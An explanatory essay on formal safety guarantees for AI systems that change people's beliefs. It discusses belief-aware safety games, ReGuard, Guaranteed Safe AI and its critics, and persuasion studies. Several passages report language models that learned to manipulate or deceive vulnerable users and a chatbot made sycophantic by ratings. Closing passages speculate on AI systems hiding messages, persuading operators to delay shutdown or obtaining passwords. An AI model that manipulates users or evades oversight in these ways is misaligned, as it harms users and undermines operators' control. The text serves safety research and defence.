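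*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) presents a related method that allows for some human reaction to the robot. The method narrows the bounds according to whether the person seems to be leading or following.

Such a check needs evidence before it can widen the bounds, and the evidence may come too late. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian stands still, which is normal behaviour, until the car is 12 m away, and then runs. Even if the car detects the first running step at once, it is already too close to stop, so only a wider bound before the run would have helped.

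The check can also miss adaptation that looks like ordinary behaviour. A person who has learned that the drone always moves aside may walk straight at it. The model expects people to take direct routes, so the drone's confidence in it goes up. The drone predicts the person's path correctly and can still avoid a collision, but its confidence level doesn't show that people have started to rely on it to move.

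Finally, confidence is estimated separately for each encounter. Nakamura and Bansal's car starts each one by assigning equal probability to high and low confidence, regardless of earlier encounters. If pedestrians across a city start to run, each car has to detect this anew with each pedestrian. If the company pooled these records and found that confidence was collapsing increasingly often, it would have a reason to raise v_max for the whole fleet.

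## AI systems that can change what people believe and want

A safety proof for a car can rely partly on the limits of the human body, such as how fast a person can run across a street. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what a conversation can lead someone to believe or want. A chatbot affects the world mainly through the people who read its answers, so its safety depends on how those answers change their beliefs, their trust in it and what they do next.

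Self-driving cars also change what people believe, since pedestrians learn from them when they can safely step out. But engineers can write a car's safety proof in terms of distances and speeds, and treat that learning as a disturbance. A chatbot's answer is often meant to change what the user believes. The chatbot can also tailor its answers to each person, which gives it far more ways to influence people than a car has.

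### A safety game that includes the person's beliefs

Bajcsy and Fisac extend the safety game to chatbots and other AI systems that deal with people. Their model keeps track of three things:

- s, the state of the world, such as the balance of the user's bank account;
- z_H, the person's internal state, meaning their current beliefs and intentions;
- z_AI, the AI system's internal state, which summarises the conversation and what the system infers from it.

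Each of them changes with the actions of both sides, a_AI and a_H:

s′ = f_s(s, a_AI, a_H)

z_H′ = f_H(z_H, a_AI, a_H, o_H)

z_AI′ = f_AI(z_AI, a_AI, a_H, o_AI)

o_H and o_AI are what the person and the system observe. The main difference from most of the driving models is in the second line, where the system's action changes the person's beliefs. Those beliefs then affect what the person does. The system cannot observe z_H and usually does not know f_H, the rule by which beliefs change.

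Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as the continued satisfaction of a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot gives the seemingly harmless instruction to microwave the kernels in a bowl, the child may pick a metal one. A safety filter should predict this and specify a microwave-safe bowl.

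Because the system can't predict with certainty what a person will do, Bajcsy and Fisac want it to stay safe under "any conceivable human behavior". This is the same worst-case game as for robots, except that the system assigns a set of permitted human actions to each of its own internal states. Their theorem likewise guarantees that a filtered system starting in a safe state stays safe whatever permitted actions the person takes.

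The theorem covers only failures that the system can detect. Real harm depends on s and z_H, but the filter checks z_AI, so the safety condition still holds if an answer humiliates somebody and the system does not detect it. A car has less of this problem because a collision is easy to detect.

The set of permitted actions also depends on z_AI, which the system changes as it talks. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the set could leave out reckless behaviour, such as doing something harmful while knowing the consequences. Once the chatbot has warned the child about metal bowls, the analysis could assume that the child will not use one, but a real child may ignore the warning. The system could also extend its guarantee to more situations just by giving more warnings, and people would probably pay less attention to each one.

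A filter based on worst-case analysis may favour answers that narrow people's choices. Suppose someone asks how to invest an inheritance. They might choose any of five options after a balanced explanation, one of which could ruin them, but would leave the money in the bank after a frightening answer. The filter would block the explanation and allow the frightening answer, although most people would be better off with the explanation.

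### Bounds that are too wide or too narrow

If the permitted set contains everything a person could do, hardly any useful system can pass. A car that has stopped cannot run anyone over, but a chatbot has no equivalent safe state, because people can hurt themselves after any answer, including a refusal. The analyst could count only the harm that the system causes, but that would require a formal definition of causation, and it is often hard to tell whether advice caused a decision.

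The analyst therefore has to assume that people won't do certain things, and the system may then lead them to do those things. Suppose the proof assumes that no user will move more than a fifth of their savings on the chatbot's advice, because nobody did so in a trial with 100,000 users. If a later version is more persuasive, or people check its answers less after months of use, some may move half their savings. The trial data were accurate, but they came from people who had used only the earlier version, and only briefly.

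One way out of this dilemma would be to limit how fast beliefs can change and prove safety only for short conversations. Belief change can be measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability a person gives a claim. Raising someone's belief in a false claim from 1% to 90% raises the log-odds from −4.6 to 2.2. If one message could shift the log-odds by at most 0.1, this change would take at least 68 messages, and a proof that relied on the person's doubt would hold for any shorter conversation.

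There is no established figure to use in place of 0.1. A single forged photograph might change someone's mind at once. The count would also have to carry over between conversations, because people remember what they have read.

### A guardrail that gives advice

In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues built ReGuard, a safety filter for language models. ReGuard is a small language model trained to predict whether an action will eventually lead to failure and to suggest a safer one. Many existing guardrails only block bad outputs, which does not help if a car is already heading for an obstacle. Pandya also led the earlier work on SLIDE, the method for robots that influence people.

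Two of the three tests involved no people, real or simulated. In the first, ReGuard steered a simple simulated vehicle using only a written description of its surroundings. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version given the exact positions. It tended to overestimate its ability to recover from a risky action. In the second, it had to keep a shopping cart under $50 and succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

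In the third test, ReGuard advised a driver simulated by another language model. One version of this driver had no particular personality, and the other followed advice only if convinced it was urgent. When ReGuard could step in with advice, the share of successful trips rose from 44.9% to 64.2% for the first version and from 26.4% to 41.6% for the second.

The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action in this test, so its task was to get the driver to take it. For the driver who needed urgency, it stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. Training for safety can teach a system to persuade, which is useful when the advice is right, but the same techniques could lead a driver to follow bad advice.

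ReGuard stepped in at 72% of time steps with the second driver. A real driver who received urgent warnings that often would probably start to ignore them, but the simulated driver followed a fixed policy. ReGuard's training objective also includes no adversary. It looks for

max over the system's policy of the smallest future safety margin

whereas Bajcsy and Fisac's game also minimises over what the person might do. The driver's reactions are part of the simulator, so the results tell us little about people who react differently. Pandya and colleagues themselves list the need for reliable simulators as a limitation.

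### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal. It combines a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier checks its outputs before they affect the world.

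If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, engineers might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this may stop being true if other drivers adapt to the car by driving more aggressively. They also argue that engineers should expect such shifts, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

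They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead listing a set of possible behaviours for each person. Each behaviour may involve chance, and the verifier has to show that the system meets the specification for every combination of people's behaviours. Engineers could still use much more precise models for the machine's own parts.

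This is a worst-case human model, so the dilemma about bounds applies here too. If the system can change people's beliefs, the set must cover people as they will be after months of talking to the system.

The specification is also difficult to write for chatbots, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it. Requiring a chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful would avoid modelling those facts, but engineers would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

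Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by noting that the most feared AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such systems are possible, they argue, so are sufficiently accurate world models. The argument is reasonable, but planning is easier than verification. A system can manipulate someone by finding one approach that works and predicting the response to it, while a proof has to cover every response to every output the system might produce.

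### How model errors add up

The paper also gives a simple illustration of how a proof could allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe according to the model should then be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, this is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. Over 1,000 steps it falls to 0.37, so an agent that works for weeks would need a much smaller ε.

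The formula requires the chance of an error at every step to be at most ε, given that no error has happened so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability of no error is 1 − nε, which is still 0.900 for 100 steps but zero for 1,000.

A more serious difficulty is that ε depends on the system's policy. Engineers estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with how people really behaved, and those people were responding to earlier policies. Imagine that the new policy makes people anxious, which the old one rarely did, and that the model is wrong 2% of the time about anxious people. If they are anxious for 30 of the 100 steps, the bound becomes

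0.999^70 × 0.98^30 ≈ 0.51

This could easily have gone unnoticed in the earlier data. If people were anxious in only one step out of 1,000 under the old policy, the 2% error rate would have added 0.00002 to the measured ε. The new policy may also have been chosen over alternatives because the model was wrong about anxious people and so predicted unusually good results, as can happen with cars that plan to influence drivers.

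Engineers could measure ε again after each small change to the policy, as with the safety radius around pedestrians. They could instead use the largest ε for any state of mind the system might produce. But they would have no data on states nobody has yet been in, so that figure would be largely a guess.

### The critics and a reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that a proof can only cover a simplified representation of the world. He does not expect chatbots to come with proofs that they will never misinform anyone. It is unclear whose beliefs such a proof should model, because a user may post a chatbot's answer online or put it in a speech.

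Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats matter and why. He also argues that neural networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools.

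*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, largely agrees with the critiques about neural networks but replies that the guarantees concern the world model. It adds that this model does not have to be exact. The model can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, and a proof can use that limit as long as it is correct. A monitor would compare the model with real observations and switch to a more cautious backup system if they didn't match.

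This is a good answer for temperatures, because physics and engineering can provide a trustworthy limit. It is less convincing for people. The reply itself describes the approach as less suitable for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out, and as not promising for chatbots. It recommends applications such as power grids and supply chains.

Averaging may fail too if many people use the same AI system. Suppose a million households' electricity use varies around its expected level, with a standard deviation of 1 kW per household. If the households act independently, their total use has a standard deviation of only 1 MW. But if they all follow an assistant whose advice raises each household's use by 0.1 kW, the total rises by 100 MW. A grid model that assumed independence would be badly wrong, even though each household's change is well within its normal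 variation.

The reply also describes the approach as meant for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asks how anyone would set a correct outer limit on human psychology, and expects the approach to fail there. Another, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the original paper, objects that advocates discuss only well-understood domains when defending the approach's feasibility, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to show its importance. This is a fair criticism of how people have argued for the approach, but it does not affect the case for using the approach on power grids.

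Runtime monitoring can help show when a guarantee's assumptions no longer hold, so the same commenter goes too far in thinking that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The danger depends partly on whether AI systems can change people's minds and partly on whether they gain by doing so. The evidence on the first question is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint whose contributors include the UK AI Security Institute, reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people.

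The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than these experts, even when the experts chose the issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

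The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. So the experiments are not evidence that AI can manipulate people irresistibly. All the conversations were in text, and canvassers might do better face to face. A donation also does not show that someone's beliefs have changed permanently.

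Still, engineers should not use experience with human persuaders to estimate how much a conversation can change people's minds. Even a limit based on the best debaters would have been too low for these systems, which can also talk to far more people than any debater could.

### When a system gains by changing its users

A persuasive system is more dangerous if its training rewards it for changing people. Suppose a news app shows each reader a varied selection of 100 articles a month, and readers with varied tastes click on 50 of them. If the app showed mostly angry political articles instead, readers would click on only 30 in the first month, but their tastes would then narrow and they would click on 70 in each later month. Over a year, the varied selection would get 600 clicks per reader and the angry one would get 800.

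An algorithm rewarded only for this month's clicks will choose the varied selection, while one rewarded for the whole year's clicks will choose the angry one. The company may also end up with the angry selection unintentionally if it tries several algorithms rewarded for monthly clicks and keeps whichever has the most clicks at the end of the year.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when a learning algorithm would exploit its ability to change the distribution of its own inputs, for example by changing its users' tastes. They call such a change auto-induced distributional shift. It is not always harmful, and an algorithm can cause it without gaining anything.

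Researchers found that adding a layer of learning that adjusts an algorithm according to its longer-term results could reveal a hidden incentive. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong learners of this kind improved their performance by changing the users, much as a forecaster can benefit from making an outcome more predictable in performative prediction. The effect did not always appear, and regularly moving the algorithms between environments removed it in their tests. An algorithm that changes one group's tastes then gains nothing, because it has moved on to another group.

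In more recent work on chatbots that learn from users' ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025). The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who responded well to such behavior. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

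This could easily defeat an average-case guarantee. If the model manipulates the 2% of users who are vulnerable and treats the rest well, it behaves acceptably in 98% of cases, and a test with 50 randomly chosen users has about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones. Additional safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

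The users in that study were simulated, but a milder effect has occurred with real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This shows that ratings can teach a system to please people, but not that the system planned to change them, which would require it to accept a worse result now for a better one later. Bajcsy and Fisac worry that future systems with longer planning horizons could plan such changes on behalf of a third party, at their users' expense.

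### Limiting what the system can tell people

One possible defence is to restrict how much an AI system can communicate. The reply to critics proposes requiring a proof that each solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information, and it would have no freedom over the wording to hide a message in its answer.

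The limit is looser if several solutions are acceptable, since choosing among 1,000 of them can convey about 10 bits. The limits also have to cover repeated use, because 1,000 one-bit choices could convey about 125 characters of ordinary text. One commenter interprets the proposal as an assumption that people can safely receive some number of bits, N, from a hostile AI system. The commenter adds that nobody knows a good value for N, that the value probably differs between a minute and a year, and that a system could leak more information through its response time.

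Capping the number of bits in a message limits how precisely a system can tailor it, but even a very short message can have a large effect. A fire alarm conveys about one bit and can empty a building. Even when a question has only one correct answer, that answer may itself be harmful, as when somebody asks which advertisement would win the most votes.

The method's main drawback is that it limits usefulness. It suits a mathematical problem with one answer, but advice, teaching and most writing have many acceptable answers. A commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work could meet the requirement, and the reply gives no estimate.

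Looser limits might still help. In the persuasion experiments, coached experts matched the AI when it was restricted to human speed and message length. A company could apply similar restrictions to conversations about politics or money without making its chatbot useless. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached expert. It would also be hard to prove anything from such a restriction without knowing how much people change over many conversations.

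### Penalising changes in people

Another approach is to let the system talk freely but penalize it for changing its users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would respond to a new recommendation policy, then rewarded the policy for keeping those changes within limits they considered safe. In simulations, the resulting recommenders avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

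In the news example, the penalty would have to outweigh the 200 extra clicks a year that the app gains from each reader whose tastes it narrows. If the model detects only half of the change, the penalty for each detected unit must be twice as large. A new policy may change people in ways that are absent from past data, and the penalty would be least reliable in those cases, where it is also most needed.

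The designers also have to choose a baseline for measuring the app's influence, because readers' tastes would change somewhat even without it. An AI tutor is supposed to change what students believe, and a doctor's chatbot should persuade some patients to take their medicine. A penalty on all change would make such systems useless, so somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable. Asking users afterwards isn't enough, because successful manipulation may leave them satisfied.

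Building the model also carries a risk, because a company that can predict how people's beliefs respond to its system could use those predictions to manipulate them. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this risk in their own proposal. They hope that safety filters will be harder to misuse, because a filter needs only a set of plausible responses, not the likelihood of each one.

### Guarantees that do not depend on people

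Engineers can prove some properties without a human model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. A proof about a login system needs no assumptions about how people behave because it can cover every possible input, whether from a person or an AI system.

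These guarantees can hold while the protection fails, because the protection depends partly on human judgement. An AI system could persuade an employee to reveal a password, and the login system would then let the intruder in while working exactly as its proof requires. Likewise, if a DNA synthesiser accepts only sequences on an approved list, an AI system may try to persuade the people who maintain the list.

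That is still an improvement, because the system has fewer people to influence and fewer decisions to affect. An organisation can train those people, limit their contact with the AI system and require two of them to approve each change. If the system could persuade each person 10% of the time, and the two outcomes were independent, it would persuade both 1% of the time. The outcomes may not be independent, though, because an argument that convinces one expert is more likely to convince another. It would help if the second person did not see the AI system's argument and had to check the proposed change by other means.

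Safety also depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. A remote off switch can work perfectly and still fail to protect anyone if an AI system persuades the operator to wait. If the chip instead stops after a fixed time unless somebody renews its permission, the system turns off when the operator is distracted or undecided.
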